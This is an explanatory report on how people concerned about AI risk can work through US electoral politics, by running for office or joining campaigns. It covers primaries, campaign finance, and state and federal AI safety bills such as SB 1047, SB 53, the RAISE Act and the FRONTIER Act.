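# Working on AI risk through US elections: running for office and campaign work

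## How US elections work and why people worried about AI take part

People who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI can enter US electoral politics mainly by running for office or by working to get other candidates elected. AI risk here means the chance that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm. This could happen through misuse, for instance if a terrorist group used a model to help design a pathogen. Humans might also lose control of systems that act on aims nobody intended, or a small group might use AI to take an extreme share of power. Private companies build most of these systems, subject to existing laws. A legislature can require a developer to test a model before release, report accidents or pay for damage. A president or governor can sign or veto such a bill, and appoints many of the people who enforce it. Voters choose these officials, which is why some people worried about AI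 have started canvassing for candidates.

### The two paths

*US electoral politics*, a 2026 career review, divides this work into two paths, running for office and working on campaigns. Its publisher, 80,000 Hours, is a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to tackle large global problems. A candidate who wins holds the powers of the office directly. A campaign professional is paid to help candidates win, either on a campaign's own staff or in an organisation that supports campaigns, such as a party committee. Campaign professionals can lose one race and move on to the next, but any effect they have on AI comes through the votes and decisions of the people they help elect, so their choice of candidate matters a great deal.

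Several related jobs also shape AI policy. A senator's aide, on a public salary, drafts bills and briefs the senator. A lobbyist tries to persuade whoever is in office on behalf of a company or a cause. Civil servants carry out the laws and mostly stay in their jobs when administrations change. As 80,000 Hours points out, they answer to political appointees, who answer to elected executives, while legislators control agency budgets and write the laws that agencies enforce. Electoral work comes before all of these, since it helps decide who holds elected office. People move between electoral work and these jobs, and many officials hire their former campaign staff as aides.

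### Offices, terms and elections

Americans elect officials at federal, state and local level on fixed dates, and no president or governor can call an early election.

| Office | How many | Term |
|---|---|---|
| President | 1 | 4 years |
| US Senate | 100, two per state | 6 years; about a third of seats come up every two years |
| US House of Representatives | 435, one per district | 2 years; every seat comes up each time |
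| Governor | 50 | 4 years (2 in New Hampshire and Vermont) |
| State legislator | More than 7,000 | 2 or 4 years, depending on state and chamber |
| Local offices (mayor, city council, county board) | Hundreds of thousands | Mostly 2 to 4 years |

Congress consists of the House and the Senate, and a bill must pass both before it reaches the president. States write their own laws on many subjects, including AI, but Congress can pass a law that overrides them, which lawyers call pre-emption. Local officials have little direct say over AI, but many people who later reach higher office start there. Congressional elections held halfway through a president's term, as in November 2026, are called midterms.

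Filling most offices takes two elections. The primary decides each party's nominee, and the general election in November decides which nominee takes office. In most states, the candidate with the most votes wins the general election, even without a majority. States differ in who may vote in a primary. *Primary Election Types* (2025), a guide from the federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC), counts 22 states whose primaries are open to all voters or at least to those who belong to no party. Another 10 states and Washington, D.C., admit only a party's registered members, and 13 fall somewhere in between. The other five have their own rules. Some of them put every candidate on one primary ballot and send the top two or top four to the general election, where two members of the same party can face each other.

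A safe seat is one that a single party is almost certain to win, so the primary usually decides who holds it. Most House seats are safe. Lopez (2026), in *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive*, reports that in February 2026 the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates races, listed 18 of the 435 seats as toss-ups and another 18 as leaning towards one party. The primary looked likely to decide, in effect, more than nine in ten races. Lopez also reports that Unite America, a group that wants to open primaries to more voters, calculated that 7 per cent of voters in effect chose the winners of 87 per cent of House races in 2024.

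The word "almost" in that definition mattered in November 2026, when Democrats won at least 257 House seats, their most since 2008 (Rakich, *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, 2026). By the morning after the vote, they had taken four districts that Donald Trump had carried by more than 15 percentage points two years before (Heath and Lange, *Factbox-Seven numbers that explain Democrats' US midterm rout*, 2026). One was in Indiana, where the sitting Republican, Victoria Spartz, lost easily. By 23 November, Democrats had flipped 46 Republican-held districts (Hindustan Times, *How Democrats broke into Republican America*, 2026), more than the total number of seats listed as competitive nine months earlier. Still, 46 is about a tenth of the House, and the year was unusually lopsided. In most districts, the primary remained the decisive contest.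 A wave against Democrats would put some of their safe seats at risk in the same way.

A seat is open when its current holder is not running again. Sitting members start with name recognition, donors and a record of helping constituents, and few of them lose a primary. An open safe seat is therefore often a newcomer's best chance of reaching Congress, and many candidates tend to run for it.

### Money

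Federal law limits what a donor may give to a candidate for Congress or the presidency. In the 2025–26 cycle, an individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), a chart from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. The primary and the general election count separately, so one supporter could give $7,000 in all. A political action committee (PAC) pools donations and passes them on to candidates, and one that supported several candidates could give each of them $5,000 per election. These limits applied until election day, 3 November 2026. The FEC adjusts the individual limit for inflation in odd-numbered years (Stoetzer, 2025, *Contribution limits for 2025-2026*), so a new figure is due in 2027. Candidates may spend as much of their own money as they like. States set their own rules for state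 and local races.

Because of the cap on contributions, candidates spend much of their working day asking for money. Someone who wants $1 million for a primary and can't fund the campaign themselves needs at least 286 people to give the maximum, and most donors give far less than that.

On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the limits on what parties could spend in coordination with their own candidates, which had been $63,600 in most House races (Roll Call, *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits*, 2026). The limits on individual donations remain, but Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent that large donors could now use the parties to get around them. Parties usually save their money for the general election, so the ruling probably matters less to a newcomer in a crowded primary than to a nominee in a close November race.

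Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. In practice, a super PAC buys its own advertisements for or against a candidate, who cannot legally ask for them or help plan them. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision allowed corporations and unions to spend without limit on elections and a later case, *SpeechNow*, applied the same reasoning to committees (Congressional Research Service, *Super PACs in Federal Elections*). Individuals, companies and unions may give to them, but foreign nationals and federal contractors, among others, may not (FEC, *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*). The committees must report their donors, but if a donor is another organisation, the original source of the money may stay hidden. Donors from the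 AI industry and donors who want stricter rules for AI have both set up super PACs.

### One seat, from announcement to oath

In a hypothetical House district that is safe for one party, the member announces in May 2027 that she will retire at the end of her term. A software engineer from the same party decides to run, and announces after some weeks of calls to local party figures and possible donors. Once the campaign has raised or spent more than $5,000, the engineer has 15 days to file a statement of candidacy with the FEC, naming the committee that will handle the money. The engineer then spends a long stretch fundraising, hiring and meeting voters, and the campaign files a public financial report every quarter.

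To appear on the primary ballot, the engineer must also meet the state's requirements by collecting signatures, paying a fee or both. The deadline may fall anywhere from late 2027 to mid-2028. Suppose the primary is in June 2028, five candidates split 60,000 votes, and the engineer comes first with 31 per cent. Some states, mostly in the South, would then hold a runoff between the top two. In this state, the engineer wins the nomination with fewer than 19,000 votes in a district of about 760,000 people.

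The general election follows on 7 November 2028, and in a safe district it is usually a formality. State officials certify the count while the winner hires staff and asks party leaders for committee places. On 3 January 2029, about twenty months after the retirement that opened the seat, the new House meets and elects its Speaker, who then swears in the members together. The term lasts two years, so in a state with early primaries the engineer would face voters again in March 2030, fourteen months after taking the oath.

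In a competitive district, the steps and dates are the same, but the general election in November is harder to win than the primary. The national parties and super PACs also get involved in the general election.

### Why the United States

Nearly all the writing on this kind of career comes from the United States, and so do the recent cases. 80,000 Hours regards the country as the most influential actor on most of the problems it considers pressing. The federal government spends more than $7 trillion a year. Many of the leading AI companies are in California, whose market is so large that a company may find it simpler to follow Californian rules everywhere than to run a different version of its product elsewhere.

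The American system also gives individuals unusual room to act. In Britain, voters elect a member of Parliament for each constituency, but there are no state-run primaries. Parties vet would-be candidates and local members generally choose from those who pass, so an outsider cannot win a nomination over the party's objections by appealing to the public. The leaders of whichever party can command a majority in the House of Commons form the government, which controls most of the House's timetable, so bills from ordinary members rarely become law without its help. Party managers called whips tell members how to vote. In July 2024 the Labour Party suspended seven members of Parliament for six months after they voted against the government on child benefits. American parties have much weaker tools because they cannot stop a rebel from entering the next primary, and any member of Congress can introduce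 a bill. A Briton who wanted to change AI policy through politics would have more reason to start with ministers and the party leadership than with a single seat.

### The argument for taking part

80,000 Hours accepts that one person's chance of changing an election will often be modest, but holds that the stakes make the attempt worthwhile. For a campaign professional, the reasoning amounts to multiplying how much they change a candidate's estimated chance of winning by how much better that candidate would be than whoever would otherwise hold the office. If the difference between the two officeholders is very large, the work can be worthwhile even when the change in the chance of winning is small.

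The case for working on elections begins with the claim that who holds office matters for AI. The 80,000 Hours review argues that politicians differ widely in competence, judgment and openness to expert advice, even within the same party. Its examples are Scott Wiener, a Democrat who wrote an AI safety bill in the California senate, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a master's degree in AI who led the House's task force on the subject. Both held safe seats, and the review argues that a different winner of either primary would probably not have done the same work. Party control is also said to matter, because the majority sets the agenda and because, on the most widely used measure of voting records, the most moderate Democrat in Congress is still to the left of the most moderate Republican. State offices matter partly because they affect federal ones. State legislatures draw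 many of the district maps, and a state senator today may be a presidential candidate in twelve years.

A second premise is that people can change results. Some elections are extremely close: 537 votes in Florida decided the presidency in 2000, and a tie in one district in Virginia's 2017 election left control of the state's lower house to a random draw. Others have little or no competition. Six candidates for the California state assembly had no opponent in their 2024 primaries, and one of them had none in November either. According to 80,000 Hours, better-run campaigns win more votes, and many campaigns choose their tactics out of habit or on the advice of consultants with something to sell. In response to the worry that elections are zero-sum, with each side matching any talent the other adds, 80,000 Hours argues that skilled staff are too scarce for rivals to match every gain, and that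 thoughtful people entering both parties could improve politics whoever wins.

The last premise is that too few able people go into electoral politics. State legislators earn less than $45,000 a year on average. Many capable people dislike asking for money, and 80,000 Hours thinks those who don't mind it often care more about advancement than results. Fewer than a tenth of recent House members had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a technically trained member could easily be the only expert in the room. Campaigns are also short of good staff, and a newcomer who does well can rise quickly. The review even says its readers would probably do better in office than whoever they replaced, though it acknowledges that people with other views on which problems are pressing might disagree.

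Elections also appeal to some people who expect AI to transform the world soon, because a campaign can take on a newcomer within weeks and the result arrives within a year or two. *2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics* (Richardson, 2025) discussed the idea of running a presidential candidate in 2028 on a platform of preventing an AI catastrophe, ideally alongside congressional candidates from both parties. Richardson argued that people in AI safety, unlike those in ordinary politics, mostly did not know who their base was, which messages worked or how their opponents saw them, and doubted that they could find out by reasoning alone. The post proposed starting earlier and smaller, perhaps with the 2026 midterms, so that the first big test of public support would come before a campaign that had to succeed. Richardson was not very confident that elections deserved priority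 over other work on AI safety. The post also assumed that transformative AI would arrive before 2033, which leaves time for two presidential elections at most.

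## What an elected official can do about AI

The case for electoral work depends partly on what the winner can do in office. A legislator can write a bill but needs a majority of colleagues to pass it. Presidents, governors and attorneys general can often act alone, though only within the powers that a constitution or an existing law gives them.

### The powers of legislators

Any member of Congress or of a state legislature can write a bill, but most bills die in committee. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers of Congress by September 2026. Good wording can still spread from one legislature to another. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal analysis of that year's main federal proposal, found that some of the proposal's clauses came almost word for word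 from a Californian law.

Committees then amend bills, often changing much of their substance. In August 2024 a committee of the California assembly amended SB 1047, an AI safety bill, after the AI company Anthropic asked for changes. The amendments dropped a proposed state agency for advanced models and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. A member who understands the technology probably has more influence at this stage than in the final vote, since few colleagues will study the bill's definitions.

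One vote can decide whether a bill passes, though it seldom does. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Her vote alone would have defeated the bill that day. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1.

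Committees also hold hearings, where they question executives and officials, and they can subpoena people who refuse to come. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that Congress should consider licensing the most capable models, but no licensing law followed. Hearings put companies' promises on the record and can give a bill its first publicity, though they don't change the law by themselves. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, picks the subject and most of the witnesses.

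Control of budgets may be the most useful power for a member of Congress who can't get a bill passed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests advanced models for the federal government. A law can authorise money for such an office, but Congress must still provide it through yearly spending bills. In Representative Jay Obernolte's press release *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Florida Republican Scott Franklin mentioned securing extra funds for CAISI in the 2027 budget. Congress could provide that money without agreeing on any new rules for AI companies.

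Senators also vote on the president's nominees. In February 2025 they confirmed Howard Lutnick as commerce secretary by 51 votes to 45, when few people thought of it as a vote on AI. Sixteen months later, the leading federal proposal would have had Lutnick's department write AI safety rules. Bullock points out that Lutnick had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

Members of Congress can speak publicly on matters where they have no vote. In August 2024, Nancy Pelosi, then a Democratic congresswoman from San Francisco, issued a statement calling SB 1047, a California state bill, "well-intentioned but ill informed". Her statement gave the state's Democratic governor some political cover for rejecting a Democratic bill.

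### Governors, presidents and attorneys general

A governor can change a bill long before the legislature passes it by threatening a veto. California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not done so in more than four decades. The governor's opinion on a contested AI bill there therefore counts for more than any legislator's. Governors also appoint the heads of most state agencies and set rules for the AI systems that the state buys.

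Presidents have similar powers over federal bills and a much larger executive branch. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Bullock writes, this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Congress had passed no law about advanced AI models, and officials used powers designed for other purposes, possibly beyond their legal limits, without first giving the company a hearing. The episode showed how fast an executive can act and how much then depends on the officeholder's judgment.

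State attorneys general, who are elected in 43 states, enforce state law. They can investigate a company, sue it and negotiate a settlement without asking the legislature. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure its business only after the company accepted conditions. One condition requires the directors to consider only OpenAI's stated mission, not investors' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. Few AI statutes constrain a company's decisions as much. The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI began as a charity, so they would not have the same leverage over Google or Meta.

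### Scott Wiener and California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who won a seat in Congress in November 2026, wrote two AI safety bills. The first, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training such a model and to be able to shut it down completely. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked developers every year, and the attorney general could have sought penalties tied to the cost of training.

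Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress. Critics argued that a company that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot control what others do with it, and would stop publishing rather than risk a lawsuit. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and could miss smaller models used in dangerous settings.

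Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener rewrote a second bill, SB 53, to follow the report. Anthropic endorsed the bill, trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1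 million per violation.

To get SB 53 signed, Wiener gave up the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing dangerous models. The remaining requirements are easy to satisfy formally. Bullock cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way under the law to demand a better one.

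### Alex Bores and New York

Alex Bores, a Democratic assembly member from Manhattan with a master's degree in computer science, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or weaken it.

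In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it in the next session. Hochul did this in December 2025. The agreed changes removed the ban on release, cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced much of the text with wording from SB 53. Bores and Gounardes kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than the one in SB 53, and gained an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write some rules. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bores later ran for Congress and lost.

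The office could matter more than anything in the original text, because it can demand more disclosure than the statute specifies. Bullock doubts this, arguing that a state financial regulator may lack the expertise and constitutional authority to supervise Californian software companies closely.

### Jay Obernolte and the federal bill

Obernolte, the California Republican who led the House task force on AI, supported a 2025 clause that would have blocked state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place. He then spent months looking for a Democrat to join a new attempt. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and said she did so because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities that the company had announced in April 2026. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that both sat on the subcommittee that handles commerce but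 neither had a leadership role on the full committee.

On 4 June 2026 they released a discussion draft, a text for comment before a bill is introduced. They argued in an op-ed, summarised in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that only a law written by both parties would last. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), took over SB 53's main duties and added outside review. Twice a year, a licensed auditor would judge whether a large developer was doing enough about catastrophic risk, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweighed that risk. CAISI would license the auditors and receive up to $100 million a year. Violations could cost a company $1 million a day.

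Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a commission of House Democrats, refused to support the draft the same day in its *STATEMENT* (2026). Bullock thought it the best federal framework yet but also found gaps. The draft protected employees who reported a broken law but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal, and a company could apparently hire its auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the advice.

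In July the same six sponsors introduced a narrower successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. Companies could challenge an order, and no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

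| Text | Main duties on the largest developers | Penalties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit, no release of models posing unreasonable risk | Tied to training cost | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Published framework, incident reports, protection for employees who raise concerns | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
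| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act draft (federal) | Similar to SB 53, plus audits twice a year | Up to $1 million a day | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, outside assessment, obedience to emergency orders | Up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Not passed |

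### Why pre-emption decides what a state office is worth

A state legislator can influence AI far beyond the state because AI companies want to sell their products in it. A state senator from San Francisco wrote rules that now bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the text has influenced laws in New York and Illinois. Congress could remove that leverage with a single law pre-empting state AI rules.

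The June draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development included training a model, changing it and deciding before release whether it was safe enough. States could have kept laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud or negligence, and rules about how people use AI after its release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a document from Trahan's office listed some of the laws the draft would have blocked, including a California law on disclosing training data and the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

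Supporters wanted one national standard. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Bullock's argument for federal rules is that states lack the staff to enforce complicated ones. Illinois requires audits, for example, but the company chooses and pays its own auditor and the state's law gives no agency explicit power to set standards, so auditors may end up competing to be the least demanding.

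Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, called the pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state rules into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, objected that the draft protected people less than the laws it would displace. Bullock objected to its scope. No existing pre-emption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so its coverage was uncertain, and a court would probably read it as reaching beyond the three safety laws. Bullock would have accepted a pre-emption that only replaced those three laws with federal ones.

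The FRONTIER Act moved towards such an exchange. It would bar state rules on developer disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but only where they concern catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, govern their own use of AI and enforce general laws. The bar does not obviously cover a state ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one Hochul removed from the RAISE Act. But the Act drops the three-year limit, so its pre-emption would not expire.

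By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any such law. The Senate had removed the first attempt in July 2025, and Republicans left another out of the annual defence bill that December after opposition from both parties, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order cannot cancel a state law without a judge's agreement. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it expires and a member must reintroduce it.

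Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects this to leave the patchwork of state laws in place while making a federal standard possible. The House Democrats who rejected the June draft will be in the majority, which probably makes pre-emption without safety duties less likely. The effect on the chances of a deal that combines pre-emption with safety duties is less clear, especially as Trump would still have to sign it.

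The timing of a federal bar on state AI rules matters to someone choosing which office to run for. If Congress passed a three-year bar in June 2027, a state assembly member who took office that January and won re-election once would spend about three of their first four years unable to write rules on how companies develop AI. The seat would still be of some use for writing rules on how people use AI and as a step to Congress. A state attorney general would lose much less, because both federal texts would let attorneys general receive companies' safety reports and sue over violations.

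### Whether the individual matters

80,000 Hours holds that the person in a seat matters as well as the party, but most of the statistical evidence is about the party. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) examined very close US House elections between 1946 and 1995. Chance settles many such races, so districts that barely elected a Democrat should on average resemble those that barely elected a Republican. Yet the Democratic and Republican winners were about 48 points apart on a 100-point index of liberal voting.

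The study also tested whether strong competition pulls members towards the centre. A party that barely wins a seat is much more likely to hold it at the next election, so its opponents are in a weaker position. If weakness forced candidates to compromise, their later voting records would be more moderate. There was almost no sign of this in the records, so elections changed policy by changing who held the seat.

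Party control has a smaller effect on state policy. *Incremental Democracy* (Caughey, Warshaw and Xu, 2017) found that electing Democrats moved state policy to the left, but only modestly compared with the lasting differences between states. Party is an even weaker guide to AI policy. One Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 and another cut back the RAISE Act, although Democrats had written both bills.

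None of this separates the effect of the individual from that of the party, because the two candidates in a close general election differ in both. Washington (2008), in *Female Socialization*, came closer by comparing members of Congress who had the same number of children, and found that those with more daughters cast more liberal votes, particularly on reproductive rights. Since parents don't choose a child's sex, the result is good evidence that personal experience affects how politicians vote. But the study covers only votes, and the records of Wiener, Bores and Obernolte rest mainly on bills they wrote. The only available way to judge how much those bills depended on them is to ask what a replacement would probably have done.

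Another San Francisco Democrat would almost certainly have voted for SB 53 if someone else had written it. It is harder to say whether anyone else would have written it. Advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, sponsored SB 1047 and might well have found another author among the other 119 legislators. But Wiener chaired the senate's budget committee, had a record of passing difficult bills, and tried again after SB 1047 was vetoed. A replacement author would probably have produced something later or weaker, and since New York and Congress both borrowed from SB 53, a delay in California would have delayed their work too. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an individual changing policy.

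Bores's contribution looks smaller. A typical Manhattan Democrat would have supported the RAISE Act but not written it, and Gounardes or another legislator could have carried a similar bill. Hochul's changes then brought the law close to SB 53, which already applied to the same companies. Without Bores, New York might not have the faster reporting or the new office, and Congress might be under somewhat less pressure, with one fewer large state involved.

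Obernolte's seat is the hardest to judge. 80,000 Hours is surely right that an ordinary Republican from the district would not have led the task force. But the White House and much of the industry wanted pre-emption, so another Republican would have taken it up, perhaps as the 2025 clause with no safety duties. If so, Obernolte's effect was to add audits and emergency powers to a bill that was coming anyway. Alternatively, a cruder bill may have kept failing, and Obernolte's skill and Trahan's support may have made pre-emption more likely to pass. Someone who thinks the state laws are worth more than the federal duties, as Bullock thought of the June draft, could reasonably prefer a less capable member in that seat.

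## What limits elected officials

An official who cares more about AI than any likely replacement still needs other people's consent to change a law. For example, an actuary who wins an open House seat as a Democrat in November 2026 might want a law requiring AI companies to let independent experts test their most advanced models before release. She would take the oath on 3 January 2027 and have two years before any bill she introduced expired.

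### How often lawmakers succeed

Members of the 2023–24 Congress introduced about 16,000 bills, of which 274 (under 2 per cent) became law. That figure understates what members achieve, because leaders often fold the text of one bill into another. Still, even the most effective lawmakers see most of their bills fail. John Curtis, a Utah Republican who was then in the House, introduced 48 bills in those two years, according to Basin Now's *Center For Effective Lawmaking Ranks Curtis Among Most Effective Lawmakers* (2025). Three became law and parts of three others went into larger bills, so at most one in eight became law in whole or in part.

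*Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) ranks Curtis fifth among House Republicans. Volden and Wiseman are political scientists who have scored every member of Congress back to the 1970s. A member's score depends on how far the bills they sponsor get through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action on the floor, passage by the chamber and enactment. Important bills count for more than ceremonial ones. Curtis scored 4.293, and the average in each chamber is 1.

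The raw score depends heavily on position, so Volden and Wiseman also calculate a benchmark for each member based on seniority, party and any committee chair the member holds. Newcomers have lower benchmarks than senior colleagues, and newcomers in the minority have the lowest, because members in those positions usually get much less passed. A member who beats the benchmark by 50 per cent "exceeds expectations", the top category (Vanderbilt University, 2025), but can still have a low score. If the actuary's benchmark were 0.4, for example, she would reach the top category with a score of 0.6, which is well below that of the average member.

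Some first-term and minority-party members do reach that category. The Washington Informer reported that Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's delegate, reached it again in 2023–24 while her party was in the minority. Norton could not vote on the final passage of bills, though many of hers dealt with the District's own affairs, which few colleagues compete to handle. Volden, quoted by Vanderbilt, attributes success to hard work, policy expertise and a willingness to look for partners in the other party. The scores probably undervalue some useful work on AI, since members get no credit in them for helping to block a bad clause or asking a good question at a hearing.

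### Voters

In most election years, about nine in ten House members who seek reelection win. Members still worry about losing, and those who kept their seats in 2026 will have become more careful after seeing Republicans lose supposedly safe districts.

Voters don't seem to be the main obstacle to an AI testing law. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an October poll in which most voters thought Congress and the Trump administration were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and most wanted new rules. But the views people express in a poll may not decide their vote. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found voters angry about data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems. Two days after the election, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democrats' leader, named the effect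 of data centres on energy bills as one of his priorities for the new year.

The actuary's constituents would probably approve of her testing bill, but they would probably be more grateful for lower electricity costs. She can work on both, or explain testing with a local example, such as a hospital that AI-assisted hackers could shut down. If she holds a safe seat, she has more freedom to work on testing, because few primary voters will follow a technical bill. Her main electoral worry about AI may be an industry super PAC spending against her.

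### Time spent raising money

The best-known figure for time spent fundraising comes from a slide presentation to newly elected Democrats. PBS reported that the party's House campaign committee urged them to spend four hours of every ten-hour day calling donors, and at most four on committees, floor work and meeting constituents. Members may not have followed this advice.

A survey of 25 House members found a lower number. Associations Now's *Study* (2013) reports that in Washington they spent 17 per cent of their time on political and campaign work and 35 per cent on legislation and policy. They worked 70 hours a week there, according to Roll Call's *Recess Is Not a Vacation for Congress* (2013), so political and campaign work took about 12 hours and legislation and policy about 25. The survey is old and small, and members had a reason to play down the time they spent asking for money.

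Dean Phillips, a Minnesota Democrat, had the opposite incentive when he proposed a bill to restrict fundraising during working hours. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2022), he said members of both chambers spend a total of 10,000 hours a week on fundraising, or about 19 hours each. The true average is probably between 12 and 20 hours. At 20 hours, members would spend nearly as much time on fundraising as the survey's respondents spent on all policy work.

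Fundraising also takes up part of the working day. David Jolly, then a Republican congressman from Florida, told CBS News in *Are members of Congress becoming telemarketers?* that committees never worked through lunch because members needed that time for calls. The law forbids members to make these calls from their offices, so each party runs a call centre a few blocks away.

A member in a safe seat can raise less for her own campaign, and one with a national following can rely on small online donations. Both still face some pressure to fundraise, because the parties expect members to raise money for colleagues in close races, and those who do are better placed to ask for a good committee seat.

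### Party leaders and committees

The Speaker and the majority leader decide which bills reach the House floor. Leaders also influence committee seats and campaign money, so they can reward members who cooperate and punish others. According to 80,000 Hours, seniority, loyalty and how vulnerable a member looks at the next election determine who gets committee seats and floor time. Vulnerability can help a newcomer, since leaders want members in close districts to have achievements to show their voters.

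If House leaders refuse to schedule a bill, 218 members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition. These petitions rarely work, because members of the majority have to defy their own leaders in public. But in November 2025 four Republicans joined the Democrats to force a vote on releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, and the House then passed the bill almost unanimously.

Members have more influence when leaders need their votes. In November 2026, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland were competing to lead the new Democratic majority in the Senate. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both, asking for a plan for AI regulation from the first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). His letter called for independent testing of models and a select committee on AI, and raised the idea of banning systems that improve themselves without human control. The letter required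 little of Hickenlooper, and it brought AI safety into a leadership contest that might not otherwise have addressed it.

Most bills die in committee and never reach the leaders who schedule floor votes. The committee chair decides which bills get a hearing and which get a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to advance it. A House bill about AI companies normally goes to the Energy and Commerce Committee. If the actuary sits on Agriculture instead, she can't offer amendments or vote at that markup, however much she knows about the subject.

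A new member whose party has just taken control of the House is well placed to ask for a committee seat. Parties usually divide committee seats roughly in proportion to their strength in the House. On a committee of 50, a party with 59 per cent of the House would expect about 30 seats, five more than a party with just under half. *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), a guide by the law firm K&L Gates for companies that may face investigation, notes that members already on a committee usually stay when their party takes control. That leaves newcomers the extra seats and those of members who retired or lost. Members settle much of this informally in the ten weeks after the election, so a winner who waits until January to ask may be too late.

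### What changed in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers, with as many as 56 Senate seats by Hickenlooper's count, so they take over every committee chair from Republicans in January 2027. The new chairs weren't all official in early December, but the senior Democrat on a committee usually becomes chair.

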